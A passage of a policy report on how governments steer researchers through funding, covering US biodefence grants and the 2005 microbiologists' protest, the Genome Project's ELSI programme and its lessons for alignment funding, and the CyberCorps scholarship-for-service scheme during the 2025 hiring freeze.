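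Research was a fairly small part of the national effort, which also paid for drug stockpiles, hospital planning and sensors to detect an attack. Total civilian spending rose from $414 million in 2001 to about $7.6 billion in 2005. *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014* (Sell and Watson, 2013) puts it at between $5.5 billion and $6.4 billion a year from 2006 to 2014, excluding occasional lump sums for Project BioShield, a fund for buying vaccines and drugs.

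### Laboratories, grants and people

NIAID planned two national laboratories, one in Boston and one in Galveston, Texas. Both would have rooms at biosafety level 4, the highest, where scientists in sealed suits handle pathogens such as Ebola. Another 14 to 17 regional laboratories would work at lower levels. NIAID also funded ten regional centres, each a group of universities and other institutions. Congress provided $371 million for buildings in 2003 alone.

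NIAID spent $484 million, or 29% of its biodefence budget, on research project grants in 2005. It counted grants rather than people, so the growth of the workforce is hard to measure. If each of the roughly 800 grants added since 2001 supported three or four researchers, the new grants paid for about 2,400 to 3,200 jobs. Some of the people in those jobs were already studying the same microbes with other funding.

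### The microbiologists' open letter

In March 2005 the journal *Science* published an open letter to Elias Zerhouni, the director of NIH, from more than 750 microbiologists who had reviewed or received NIH grants. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, organised the letter. According to UCSF (2005), the signatories complained that research on a handful of potential bioweapons was taking money from subjects that mattered more to public health, such as tuberculosis and antibiotic-resistant pneumonia. Miller reports in *NIH scientists criticize agency* that another 77 scientists from NIH's own laboratories joined the protest.

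The letter counted NIAID's grants before and after the start of fiscal year 2001. The last column below corrects for the different lengths of the two periods:

| Subject of the grants | 1996–2000 | 2001–January 2005 | Change in total | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential bioweapons | 33 | 497 | 15 times as many | 17 times as many |
| Other disease-causing microbes | 627 | 457 | −27% | −16% |
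| Model microbes | 490 | 289 | −41% | −32% |

Model microbes are well-understood species that biologists use to learn how cells work in general.

### NIAID's reply

In a reply published within two weeks, NIAID pointed out that the second period was eight months shorter than the first, which made the falls look bigger than they were. The correction in the table roughly halves the fall in grants for other disease-causing microbes, but grants for model microbes still fall by about a third.

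A more serious objection was that the letter's sample came from only four of the panels that review applications. According to NIAID, 21 panels reviewed its successful applications in bacterial physiology in 2000, and 30 did in 2004. If applications moved to the newer panels, the count from the original four would fall even if the total stayed the same. Across all the panels, awards in bacterial physiology rose, especially after the biodefence money arrived in 2003.

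NIAID's non-biodefence budget also grew by 52% between 2000 and 2005, about as fast as the rest of NIH. The signatories chose a poor example in tuberculosis, because NIAID's spending on it outside its own laboratories rose by 105% between 2000 and 2004. Biodefence money paid for some of that increase, because NIAID's list of more than 50 priority pathogens included drug-resistant tuberculosis, as well as influenza and *Salmonella*.

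NIAID had better data on total funding, and the letter was wrong if it meant that infectious disease research as a whole was shrinking. But the reply does not settle the narrower complaint that research on model microbes was declining. Bacteria cause anthrax and plague, so the number of grants in bacterial physiology could rise while research on harmless species fell. NIAID gave no separate count of grants for harmless species, although it presumably had the records to make one.

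NIAID's table shows that the number of its grants outside biodefence fell by 6% between 2003 and 2005. The reply blamed inflation and a flattening budget, but these explain only part of the decline. The average cost of these grants rose by 16% in those two years, much faster than prices in general, so NIAID must also have been making larger grants.

### Displaced money and displaced people

Anthony Fauci, NIAID's director, argued that the biodefence money was never available for anything else. If NIH had turned it down, other departments would have spent it on similar work without NIH's scientific review, according to California Healthline's *Scientists Send Petition to NIH Over Concerns About Shift in Funds*. This is plausible, because President Bush's proposal for a Department of Homeland Security would have moved $1.7 billion from NIAID to the new department (Russo, *Biodefense funding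 struggle*).

NIAID went too far, though, in saying that biodefence had not diverted money from other research. Fauci moved $233 million from existing NIAID grants to developing an anthrax vaccine that the White House budget office wanted. This was one episode in a much larger programme, but it is the kind of diversion the signatories were worried about.

A government can also displace research without cutting the funding for it. When a microbiologist moves from pneumonia to anthrax, one fewer person works on pneumonia. In its reply, NIAID welcomed such moves, arguing that many bacteria share basic machinery, so discoveries about one often apply to others, and that biodefence was also creating openings for young scientists. Both points are reasonable, but they do not show who took over the work that the movers left behind.

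Whether this was misallocation depends partly on how likely a large biological attack was. Mark Wheelis, an expert on biological weapons at the University of California, Davis, thought the government had greatly overestimated the danger. The absence of a major attack since then is weak evidence for his view, because a rare disaster can be worth preparing for even if it never happens.

### What it costs to change a scientist's subject

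NIH lets scientists propose their own topics in most of its competitions, but it sometimes issues a request for applications, which sets money aside for a particular subject. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) uses these requests to estimate how much money it takes to change the direction of a scientist's research.

The method starts by measuring how close each request is to each scientist's earlier work. An algorithm compares the text of the request with the abstracts of the scientist's papers, using this formula:

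Similarity(a, b) = sum over all topics of [weight in a × weight in b]

A topic's weight in a document increases with how often the document mentions it and decreases with how common the topic is elsewhere. The weight is proportional to √(1/f), where f is the topic's overall frequency. Multiplying the weights from two documents therefore gives a factor of 1/f, so sharing a topic with a frequency of 1 in 1,000 counts 100 times as much as sharing one with a frequency of 1 in 10, if the documents mention both equally often.

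Myers then looks at who applied, using about 20 million pairs of a scientist and a request. The scientist applied in only about one pair in 1,800. Scientists were more likely to apply when the request was close to their earlier work and when it offered more money. Comparing the two effects shows how much extra money would keep a scientist just as likely to apply when a request is less similar to their earlier work.

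Competition complicates this, because a generous request attracts rivals, who deter other scientists from applying. To account for this, Myers predicts each scientist's chance of applying, adds up the predictions to estimate how many rivals scientists would expect, and includes that number in the final calculation.

The main result is that moving a scientist by one standard deviation of similarity takes a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. These figures come from the abstract of an earlier version of the paper, which Marginal Revolution reproduced in *The elasticity of science* (2018). One standard deviation is a small move. In Myers's example, a virologist has tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. A dengue vaccine trial in monkeys would be a very similar next project, and a DNA vaccine against the monkey version of HIV would be about one standard deviation further away,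 though most people outside virology would think of all three as the same job.

According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% of scientists for similarity to a request for applications had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. Such requests therefore mainly attract scientists who already do similar work.

### Limits of the estimate

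Myers measures small moves by established scientists, and the cost of a move may not rise in proportion to its size. Someone who has to learn new methods may need several years of support, or may refuse at any price. The estimate also provides little information about students. They have no equipment to replace and no reputation to lose, so they are probably much cheaper to attract, but they take years to train.

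NIH staff told Myers that they often use requests to fill gaps in the research NIH supports, so the subjects of requests are not random either. If scientists had avoided those subjects for reasons other than the cost of changing direction, such as doubts about whether the problems were solvable, the estimate would overstate that cost. Congress also influences the choice and tends to favour diseases with better scientific opportunities, which would bias the estimate downward.

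The calculation also assumes that no single scientist's decision affects the rest of the field. That is sensible for one request among hundreds, but a programme as large as biodefence brings new journals, colleagues and jobs that make it easier for other scientists to move into the field.

The evidence on what happens after the grant is mixed. In the earlier version of the paper, as summarised by Dinerstein (2019) in *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?*, many scientists went back to their old interests when the money ran out. The published version is more favourable to targeted grants and suggests that the winners may be productive enough to more than make up for the extra cost.

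NIAID paid more for biodefence research, but far less than four times the usual amount. Its average biodefence grant in 2004 was about $644,000, compared with $464,000 for its other grants, and by 2005 the difference was only about 10%. Success rates were also similar in 2004, at 25.9% for biodefence applications and 23.5% for others. Some of the additional money must have paid for working safely with dangerous microbes. If Myers is roughly right, most of the scientists who joined the programme cannot have changed their research very much, and some may not have changed it at all.

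### How to detect relabelling

NIAID also relabelled some of its research. Before 2003, it funded work on anthrax and plague from its general microbiology budget. Once it had a separate biodefence budget, it moved many such studies there, which freed money for grants on other microbes. It did this openly and probably sensibly, and the move helped the fields that the signatories wanted to protect. But some of the growth in biodefence spending paid for research that was already happening, and NIAID did not say how much.

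Counting words is the easiest way to look for relabelling by scientists. Eric Drexler, who popularised the word "nanotechnology", complained in *Nano a gigantic label* (2003) that it had become "little more than a marketing term" for work scientists had been doing for decades. American funding for the field was growing quickly at the time. *Measuring the development of a common scientific lexicon in nanotechnology* found that the share of papers in the field using a term beginning with "nano" rose from under 10% in the early 1990s to nearly 80% in 2010.

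That increase would be expected if Drexler was right, but a young field developing its own vocabulary would produce it too. Only comparing the same laboratories' work before and after the funding could distinguish the two explanations. Word searches can also overcount. NIAID noted that "plague" appeared in more abstracts than there were grants to study the plague bacterium. Myers's measure may similarly overstate how much applicants change direction when they borrow the wording of a request.

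Reading the grants is slower but more reliable. The Treatment Action Group, an organisation of AIDS activists, reviewed the abstracts of 2,625 grants and contracts in NIH's AIDS programme for *AIDS Research at the NIH* (1992). For the Institute of Medicine's *AIDS and Behavior* (1994), two staff members classified each grant, but many abstracts left out basic facts such as who the research subjects were. Applicants also have most reason to use the funder's language in their abstracts, so a careful reviewer would want to read the methods and the resulting papers as well.

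Biodefence work is easier to verify than work in most fields, because a laboratory needs special rooms and government approval to handle live anthrax. But the official definition of biodefence is broad, which makes verification harder. Sell and Watson classified 88% of the 2014 budget as funding for programmes that also had other goals, such as basic research on infections or preparation for natural disasters. These programmes may be worth funding, but a scientist can join one without changing subject.

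### What remained

Biodefence funding lasted much longer than most emergency programmes. *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs* (Watson and Watson, 2017) describes 16 years of support from both parties for defences against biological attacks and epidemics. Researchers who joined in 2003 could therefore reasonably expect to make a career in biodefence.

The programme also produced medicines. *The pharmaceuticalisation of security* reports that the government had added 11 new products to its emergency stockpile through Project BioShield and that about 80 more were in development. *Approval of Raxibacumab for the Treatment of Inhalation Anthrax* explains that scientists could not ethically infect people with anthrax to test treatments, so the Food and Drug Administration approved one of them, an antibody called raxibacumab, under a special rule based on animal studies.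 It is harder to say whether these products were worth their cost, since hardly anyone has needed them.

Some of the money eventually reached the problems that the signatories cared about. BARDA, a federal agency that Congress set up in 2006 to develop defences against biological threats, spent $959 million on antibiotics between 2010 and 2019, according to *Landscape of Push Funding in Antibiotic Research*. But the spending mostly helped companies develop drugs and did not restore grants for basic research on model microbes.

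The new laboratories had mixed results. In 2021 scientists at the University of Texas Medical Branch, which runs the Galveston laboratory, tested whether Pfizer and BioNTech's covid vaccine worked against new variants of the virus. They could do this quickly because they already had staff and secure rooms. The university had a strong group of virologists before 2001, so the biodefence programme deserves only part of the credit. In Boston, builders finished the national laboratory in about 2008, but local opposition, lawsuits and safety reviews kept live pathogens out of its most secure rooms for roughly a decade.

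Training more people to handle dangerous pathogens also adds to the risk the programme is meant to reduce. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters came from Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's own biodefence laboratory, who died before the case could go to trial. Suppose each person with access to such pathogens has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of causing a serious release, whether by accident or on purpose. A workforce of 1,000 would then cause about one release a century, and a workforce of 10,000 about one a decade. The true probability is unknown and depends heavily on training and security, but the risk grows with the number of people unless safety improves at the same rate. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear* counts well over 50 laboratories at the highest safety level worldwide, including some still under construction. Many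 belong to other countries and are unconnected to the American programme.

Some researchers have since lost funding because of concern about accidents. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that paused federal money for experiments that might make pathogens more dangerous. According to a legal analysis by Bloomfield, the order defined such experiments very broadly, and NIH suspended dozens of studies.

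## The genome project's programme on ethics, law and society

Biologists had tried once before to plan for harm their own research might do. The Human Genome Project, which officially began in 1990, aimed to read all of human DNA in 15 years for about $3 billion. From the start it also paid lawyers, philosophers, doctors and social scientists to study what might go wrong when people could read it. This work became the ELSI (ethical, legal and social implications) programme.

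### An answer to a reporter

At a press conference in October 1988, James Watson, who led the genome project at NIH, answered a reporter's question by promising 3% to 5% of the project's budget for studies of its social effects. Juengst, who ran the programme at NIH from 1990 to 1994, writes in *Self-Critical Federal Science?* (1996) that this surprised Congress as much as it surprised biologists.

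The programme had plenty to study. A genetic test can reveal a healthy person's high risk of disease years before doctors can do anything about it, and an insurer or employer might use the result to turn that person away. People also remembered the eugenics movement, which had led American states to sterilise people by force. Two official studies had already described such problems, but neither suggested that the project should pay for research on them.

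The programme started with 3% of the grant budget of NIH's genome centre, and its share reached 5% in 1991. Senator Al Gore pressed the Department of Energy, the project's other American sponsor, to contribute too, and it added 3% of its own genome budget. In 1993 Congress made 5% the legal minimum for the NIH share, according to *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022).

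Watson's motives are disputed. Hanna (1995), in *Society's Choices*, reports that some observers saw the money as an "unavoidable political tax" on the science. Lori Andrews, a law professor who later chaired the programme's advisory group, recalled Watson saying he had wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done". The quotation is second-hand, and Watson may have been joking. He also suggested that the share could rise to 10% by 1996, which is hard to reconcile with wanting the programme to fail.

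### What the money paid for

The National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) is the NIH institute that grew out of the genome centre. Its annual spending on the programme grew from $1.57 million in 1990 to $23.5 million in 2023, according to NHGRI's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024). By the end of fiscal 1999, NHGRI had spent more than $58 million on the programme and the Department of Energy had spent $18.2 million. If NHGRI's spending rose fairly steadily after that, its total by 2023 was roughly $450 million. Over 35 years it has funded more than 600 projects, according to NHGRI's *Genomics and Society Working Group Annual Report to Council* (2026).

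Most of the money funds research on topics that scholars propose themselves. In 2023 this research received 60%, while 22% went to centres and other projects that NHGRI had designed, and 11% to training.

Training started slowly. In the early years the programme supported only people who already had doctorates, partly because no university was ready to run a full graduate programme in the subject. NHGRI began to fund centres of excellence in 2004, 14 years after the programme started. The centres were meant to bring different disciplines together, train new scholars and eventually support themselves. Eleven full centres received funding for four to ten years, and each involved roughly 10 to 25 researchers. The centres programme ended in 2024.

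### Where the trainees went

In *Analysis of the Impact of NHGRI's Centers for Excellence in ELSI Research*, Anstice and Kaufman (2024) followed 152 people who had trained at the centres. About 24% later won NIH grants for ELSI research, and another 34% went to work in related fields. At least 58% therefore stayed in or near the subject, a respectable share for a field with few departments of its own.

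The centres also seem to have become the field's main training grounds. NHGRI made 37 career awards to individual ELSI researchers between 2007 and 2024, and about two-thirds went to people who had trained at a centre or at a university that used to have one. Such universities also hold all of its current ELSI training grants to institutions. Stanford, for example, now runs a fellowship that builds on its years as a centre, according to the Stanford Center for Biomedical Ethics' *About the Fellowship in ELSI Research*.

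As with ARPA's laboratories, the results can't be attributed to the training alone, because the centres were at strong universities and probably attracted the most committed applicants. NIH did not require evaluation during the programme, so Anstice and Kaufman, who both worked at NHGRI, had to assemble the evidence afterwards. The numbers are also small, with 37 career awards in 18 years, or about two a year.

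The centres' senior staff came mostly from older disciplines. Of 165 people, 35 had their highest degree in medicine, 26 in law and only seven in bioethics. This probably helped the field to last, since a law professor who loses an ELSI grant still has a job. Younger people who specialised early are more vulnerable to losing grants. In January 2026 NHGRI's advisers said that trainees needed help finding jobs, including jobs that don't depend on federal money. The institute still plans to fund research, and in May 2026 it proposed renewing its main ELSI grants with only minor changes (NHGRI's *Renewal of Ethical, Legal and Social Implications (ELSI) Research (Clinical Trial Optional)* (2026)).

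The programme therefore left lasting expertise, but its special funding has never ended, so nobody knows how much of the field would survive without it. The Department of Energy closed its own smaller programme once the first genome sequence was complete.

### Could scholars criticise the people who paid them?

The programme did not fund research on whether the Human Genome Project was worth its cost. George Annas and Sherman Elias, who held early ELSI grants, thought this was perhaps the most important question, but they accepted that the project was the wrong body to pay for an answer. The Council for Responsible Genetics, a campaign group, refused to apply for ELSI money because it wanted to stay independent. Boyer and McEwen, two former directors of the programme, recall in their history *Addressing Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications (ELSI)* that other critics compared the arrangement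 to a fox guarding a chicken coop.

Juengst replied that the grant system protected scholars. Panels of outside experts judged the applications, and once NIH had awarded a grant it had little control over the conclusions. Some grant holders used this freedom. Dorothy Nelkin closely analysed the metaphors that genome scientists used to promote their work, and the historian Lily Kay criticised the ideas behind it. One geneticist said they had never seen another federal science programme fund its own critics as ELSI did.

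Such examples show that NIH tolerated some criticism, but they can't show what other scholars decided not to write. Juengst suggested watching for systematic differences of opinion between people with and without ELSI funding, which would be a much better test than collecting examples of either kind.

The programme's advisers had less freedom than its grant holders. The ELSI Working Group, which advised the programme, helped set research priorities and wrote policy proposals, but Hanna notes that most of its members were temporary consultants whom the genome centre's director could dismiss at will. In 1996 the director, Francis Collins, vetoed the group's plan for a book on genetics and behaviour. Andrews resigned in protest, complaining that the centre was interfering in the group's budget and public positions. Collins denied stopping the group from expressing opinions, but said its autonomy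 had to have some limits.

Collins and his counterpart at the Department of Energy then commissioned a review. It found that the group's duties were too broad for any single body (NHGRI's *Report on the Joint NIH/DOE Committee*) and recommended that a new committee under the health secretary take over policy. The remaining members resigned, and the groups that replaced them mainly advised on grants. Boyer and McEwen describe the review as part of routine planning. Dolan and colleagues also consider whether it was a deliberate way to get rid of a troublesome group, and leave readers to decide. Either way, the people with a direct voice in policy were much easier to remove than professors with grants.

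### From research to policy

A congressional committee complained in 1992 that the programme was well designed for research and education but had no process for turning the results into recommendations. Others called it a welfare programme for underemployed philosophers. Juengst thought such criticism misunderstood the programme's purpose. He believed it should produce knowledge and a community of people who could use it, and that those people would find their own ways to influence policy.

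His best example concerns studies of families with inherited diseases. At a 1991 meeting, scientists and patients raised questions that the existing rules did not cover, such as whether a researcher may ask one family member to recruit the others. The subject was not on the programme's list of topics. More meetings followed, and in 1993 the government added a chapter on the subject to the guidebook for the boards that review research on people. A patients' organisation then turned the chapter into questions for families to ask researchers.

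Two other cases have a fairly clear chain from research to policy:

- In 1991 the programme invited proposals for research on testing healthy people for the gene that causes cystic fibrosis, and it funded seven studies. A 1997 NIH conference used the results to make recommendations, and two medical societies based their guidelines on those.
- In the mid-1990s ELSI scholars helped to write a proposal that scientists should get new consent, or an official waiver, before reusing stored tissue for genetic research. Many scientists objected that this would cost time and money, but Boyer and McEwen report that it became the basis of many of today's standard procedures.

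The programme's supporters more often mention the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, which restricts how health insurers and employers can use genetic information. Dolan and colleagues list it among the concrete results of ELSI research. Boyer and McEwen say early ELSI studies provided a foundation for it, and NHGRI says more cautiously that the studies "contributed momentum".

The cautious version is easier to defend. ELSI scholars had studied genetic discrimination since the early 1990s, and a task force that the programme set up had made detailed proposals on insurance, so lawmakers had more to draw on. But Congress was worried about the problem before the programme produced anything, and its own research office had reported on employers' use of genetic information in 1983. The law also took 18 years. Most of the people who give ELSI credit for it have managed the programme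 or received its money. They may still be right, but similar legislation could well have passed without the programme.

The programme's record on patents is weaker. The 1993 law specifically mentioned them, and Hanna complained in 1995 that the advisers had neglected commercial questions. The programme had little influence on patents until it funded a centre at Duke University years later. ELSI research then informed a government report that became part of the evidence in the 2013 case in which the Supreme Court ruled that nobody can patent a naturally occurring gene.

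### Whose questions did the field study?

Asked whether the Human Genome Project would distort research in molecular biology, the geneticist Eric Lander answered that it was much more likely to distort research in bioethics. The project could draw scholars away from subjects such as access to ordinary medical care, much as biodefence later drew microbiologists away from other diseases, though ELSI was far smaller than biodefence.

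Research within the field was distorted too. A 2000 review of the programme found very few legal, philosophical, sociological or economic analyses, and suggested that the standard NIH research grant might be responsible. NIH's reviewers were used to experiments and surveys, and a proposal to write a book looked quaint to them. Dolan and colleagues also suspect that NHGRI gives low priority to work with no medical use because it wants doctors to adopt genomics, but they leave this as a question for a future review of the grants.

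Other critics thought ELSI scholars were too alarmist. Some clinical geneticists complained that the scholars made genetic information sound uniquely dangerous, which could itself encourage stigma. Scholars whose field exists to study risks do have a reason to find them. Still, work that looks far-fetched can become useful later. Early ELSI projects on altering genes that children inherit seemed fanciful to some people, but Boyer and McEwen say those projects now inform the debate about gene editing.

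### A fixed share of the budget

Reserving a fixed share has an obvious attraction. If the technology's budget grows, so does the budget for studying its risks, and nobody has to win the argument again every year. NHGRI's recent figures, which Dolan and colleagues report, follow this pattern closely:

| Year | NHGRI budget for outside research ($ million) | ELSI budget ($ million) | ELSI share |
|---|---|---|---|
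| 2018 | 391 | 21 | 5.37% |
| 2019 | 405 | 21 | 5.19% |
| 2020 | 430 | 22 | 5.12% |
| 2021 | 437 | 23 | 5.26% |

In practice, the legal minimum of 5% has also become roughly the maximum. Nobody derived that number from an estimate of how much research was needed. Troy Duster, the sociologist who briefly replaced Andrews, called the 95 to 5 split absurd and asked, "What about 50:50?", but he gave no basis for that figure either.

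Funding set as a fixed share of a technology's budget also falls when that budget falls, even if the risks are still growing. Suppose a government spends $400 million a year on developing a technology and $20 million on its risks. When the technology is finished, the government cuts development to $100 million, and the risk budget drops to $5 million just as the public starts using it. NHGRI avoided this problem because it found plenty to do after the first genome was complete. A government could guard against it by setting a minimum in dollars as well as a percentage.

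Other countries copied the idea. The Netherlands set aside 4% of a €189 million genomics programme in 2001 (about €7.6 million), and some Norwegian programmes reserve 2% to 5%. The European Union's version, launched in 1994, was partly modelled on the American one, according to *Adapt or perish?* (Zwart, Landeweerd and van Rooij, 2014). The idea hardly spread within NIH, however. A National Academy of Sciences panel recommended extending it to the other institutes, but an assessment for NHGRI's advisory council found that their commitments were very modest.

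### How far the comparison with alignment goes

A government that spends money on AI could likewise reserve part of that money for alignment. Alignment researchers would then scrutinize the technology, as ELSI researchers did, and have similar reasons to worry about offending their funders, particularly as AI companies contribute to some alignment grants, including Britain's. ELSI's history suggests that outside panels should award these researchers long grants, and that anyone who advises on policy should be independent of the agency that promotes the technology.

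The budget share would be harder to apply to AI, because companies pay for most of the development. Five per cent of a government's AI research budget might be tiny compared with what companies spend. A law could make companies contribute, but if they could also choose the projects, they would be tempted to relabel ordinary product work as alignment research. NHGRI had less trouble with this because genome sequencing is easy to distinguish from research on ethics or law.

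ELSI scholars could also do most of their work without the genome scientists' permission. They read laws, interviewed patients and studied history, and a critic who lost an NIH grant could continue that work. An alignment researcher who wants to know whether an unreleased model deceives its users needs access to the model, and the company that owns it can refuse. So even a company that doesn't pay the researcher has a kind of influence that NIH never had over most ELSI scholars.

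Finally, training ELSI scholars did nothing to speed up sequencing, and if anything the scholars slowed it down. When they learned in the mid-1990s that most of the first human sequence would come from one person's DNA, some objected that the donor's identity might become known, and the project recruited more donors. By contrast, someone who learns to train and examine AI models for alignment research can use many of the same skills to make models more capable, and companies will pay well for those skills. Alignment graduates are therefore less likely than ELSI trainees to be left without work, but a government that pays for their training may speed up the technology it wanted them to make safe.

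## CyberCorps: scholarships in return for government service

A government that worries that companies will hire away the people it trains can require public service in return for funding their training. The United States has done this in cybersecurity since 2001 through the CyberCorps Scholarship for Service, which pays for students' degrees if they promise to work for the government afterwards. By October 2025 it had produced 5,341 graduates, according to NSF's *CyberCorps Scholarship for Service (SFS) 2025 Biennial Report* (2026). Only about 3.5% of recent graduates earned doctorates, so the program mainly trains people to defend computer systems rather than to do research.

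### What students receive and what they owe

The National Science Foundation (NSF) gives grants to universities, which choose the students. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, approves job offers and tracks graduates. The Department of Homeland Security helps students meet employers. NSF spent about $72 million on the scheme in fiscal 2025.

NSF's *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity Education Innovation and Scholarship for Service* sets out the current terms. For up to three years, students receive tuition and fees, a stipend of $27,000 a year for undergraduates or $37,000 for graduate students, and $6,000 a year for conferences, equipment and similar costs. They must be American citizens or permanent residents and must do summer internships related to AI or cybersecurity.

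Graduates owe at least one year of service for each year of support. They have 18 months to start a qualifying job and five years to complete the service. If they don't, they must repay the scholarship or the university converts it into a federal student loan, with interest running from the date of the award. Someone who completes part of the service owes proportionately less. NSF can postpone the obligation in exceptional circumstances, but it can cancel it only for death, permanent disability or extreme hardship. Between 2018 and 2025 it did so for only 18 people, 11 of them partially.

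For a master's student whose tuition is $20,000 a year, two years of support come to $126,000. That is close to the historical average of $132,000 per scholarship. *Cybersecurity Workforce* (2022), an audit by GAO, Congress's spending watchdog, reports total awards of about $621 million for 4,707 scholarships.

Under the law, at least 70% of recipients should go to federal executive agencies. GAO found that 64% of those placed by October 2021 had done so. Another 24% had joined national laboratories or federally funded research centres such as the MITRE Corporation, and GAO was still examining whether all of these jobs counted under the law. The largest employer is the National Security Agency (NSA), which had hired 846 graduates by October 2025.

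### Do they stay?

NSF reports that 95.3% of graduates had found qualifying work by October 2025. More than 80% of graduates who find a job do so within six months. GAO's lower figure of 73% for 2021 is a share of all scholarships, including those of students who had not yet finished.

The placement rate is less informative than it looks. NSF's *CyberCorps Scholarship for Service (SFS) 2023 Biennial Report* (2024) gave a rate of 94% for 4,512 graduates. If both rates cover everyone who has graduated since 2001, about 850 people found posts over the next two years, slightly more than the 829 who graduated in that time. This is surprising, because many federal agencies had stopped hiring by early 2025. Some of the 850 may have graduated before those two years. Or NSF may leave out people whose 18 months have not expired, which would delay the effect of a hiring freeze on the rate.

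There is no reliable figure for how many graduates stay in government once their obligation ends. OPM surveys them about how long they stayed in their first position. The answers from the 2024 surveys, which NSF published, were:

| Time in first position | Finished service within the past year (184 people) | Finished service one to eight years earlier (440 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 10% | 6% |
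| 1–2 years | 28% | 20% |
| 2–3 years | 40% | 22% |
| 3–4 years | 18% | 20% |
| More than 4 years | 4% | 32% |

About half of the second group stayed in their first position for more than three years, which is longer than any scholarship requires. This suggests that many people don't leave as soon as they are free to. The table may understate how long they work for the government, since it counts people as having left if they move to a different position at the same agency.

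However, people who have left government are probably less likely to answer the survey. GAO found that only 32% to 50% of recipients responded between 2014 and 2019, and that OPM did nothing about those who didn't. OPM also checked people's jobs only at the beginning and end of their service, although the law required annual proof. It could have looked for graduates in the government's personnel data, but officials told GAO those data had limitations. NSF now requires universities to provide annual proof of employment during the service period. OPM updated its system in May 2025 to record how long people stay, but this was too late for the latest report.

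Even perfect tracking wouldn't show how many graduates would have joined the government anyway. In CyberScoop's *Cyber scholarship-for-service students say government has pulled rug on them*, some participants said they had always wanted to work in government, while others said they had seen the scheme mainly as a way to pay for their education. Supervisors seem pleased with CyberCorps graduates. In NSF's latest evaluation, 72% rated them above other graduates in similar jobs.

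### The hiring freeze

Finding enough jobs was a problem from the start. In August 2003, less than two years after the first 31 students enrolled, NSF held a workshop on how to place them, described in its report *Federal Cyber Service* (2003). The problem was also getting worse just before the freeze. Between January 2024 and January 2025, the number of students at the scheme's main job fair rose from 835 to 946, while the number of agency representatives fell from 426 to 338.

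The Trump administration then froze much of federal hiring. From February 2025, agencies including NASA and the Department of Health and Human Services cancelled job offers they had made to CyberCorps students, according to emails described by Defense One (2025). The NSA also stopped hiring, according to the Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Letter to SecDef re Cyber Service Academy* (2025). In the letter, members of Congress warned that the Pentagon would lose graduates of its own, similar scholarship to private companies after budgeting more than $100,000 a year for each of them.

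Students told CyberScoop that some agencies at a September job fair had no jobs to fill, and that most of the roles on offer would not have counted towards their service. An official email in July had urged them to "Get creative in your search!" State and local governments also had few openings. More than 200 students organised to look for a way out of their debts.

It is unclear how many graduates had no qualifying job in October 2025. If NSF's placement rate covers all graduates, the number was about 250, including any who had failed to serve over the previous two decades. If the rate leaves out people who were still looking, the number could be much higher.

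The agencies responded in several ways:

- NSF stopped enrolling new students in autumn 2025 and resumed in January 2026.
- OPM promised in November 2025 to work with NSF on a "mass deferment" that would give graduates more time, as CyberScoop reported.
- In December 2025 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps run the scheme, opened 100 places to CyberCorps students, according to Route Fifty's *CISA opens 100 applications for CyberCorps students* (2025). That is equal to about a quarter of a typical year's graduates.

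CISA later cancelled its summer internships for CyberCorps students because of funding problems at its parent department. CyberMaterial reports that this was the second year of disruption for some applicants.

It isn't clear how widely OPM and NSF have applied the deferment, or whether anyone has had to repay a scholarship because of the freeze. Without an extension, people who graduated in May 2025 reached their 18-month limit in November 2026. Congress does not appear to have changed the repayment rules, and NSF still states in its 2026 terms that the law requires repayment from anyone who doesn't serve. A deferment also doesn't stop interest from accruing. At 6% simple interest, a graduate with a $126,000 scholarship who waits an extra year and still finds no job will owe about $7,600 more.

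The government has also hired technical staff through other programmes. *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks* (Robles, 2026) reports that the Tech Force, a separate two-year programme, had taken on about 500 engineers by November 2026. *Pentagon closes cyber apprenticeship applications early after receiving over 15,000* (Graham, 2026) describes similarly strong interest in the Pentagon's cyber apprenticeships. Many applicants may have been unqualified, but plenty of people clearly wanted to work for the government.

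### Who carries the risk?

A service obligation can keep people in government only while the government is hiring. Suppose 100 students graduate with scholarships of $126,000 each, and a hiring freeze leaves 40 of them without qualifying jobs. The government saves 40 salaries, and those 40 graduates owe it about $5 million in total because of a budget decision they could neither predict nor influence. An agency that withdraws an offer pays nothing towards the wasted scholarship.

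Japan's plan for postdocs also paid for training without securing the jobs that were supposed to follow, but the postdocs didn't have to return their salaries. A CyberCorps graduate who takes a private job and repays the loan may end up no worse off than someone who borrowed for the same degree. But without the scholarship, many would have chosen a cheaper degree or borrowed less, and several told CyberScoop that they regretted signing up. A hiring freeze also affects every graduate at once, while experienced workers who have lost federal jobs are looking for work too.

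Students suggested waiving the debt of anyone who can't find a qualifying job, or offering a scholarship only if a job exists for its holder. A waiver would probably be cheap. If a hiring freeze happened one year in ten and left 40% of that year's roughly 415 graduates without posts, the government would forgive an average of $2.1 million a year, or 3% of the scheme's 2025 budget. The freeze figures are invented, but even if freezes were twice as common, the cost would be only about 6% of that budget. The government can spread the cost over many years, whereas a graduate faces the whole debt at once.

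The main objection is that some graduates would avoid government jobs to get the waiver. OPM could require proof that they had applied widely and had not turned down a qualifying offer. Reserved posts would avoid this problem and would do more for national security, but agencies would have to commit money to salaries two or three years ahead, which annual budgets make difficult.

The freeze may also make it harder to recruit good students in future. Nick Leiserson, a former congressional aide whose boss had supported CyberCorps, told CyberScoop, "I don't know how you get that trust back."

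### The extension to AI

Senators Gary Peters and John Thune proposed a similar scholarship for AI in April 2021. Students would have owed a year of federal AI work for each year of support, according to Federal Times. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorised NSF to create such a programme, and section 10313(d) required the agency to report within a year on whether one was needed and feasible.

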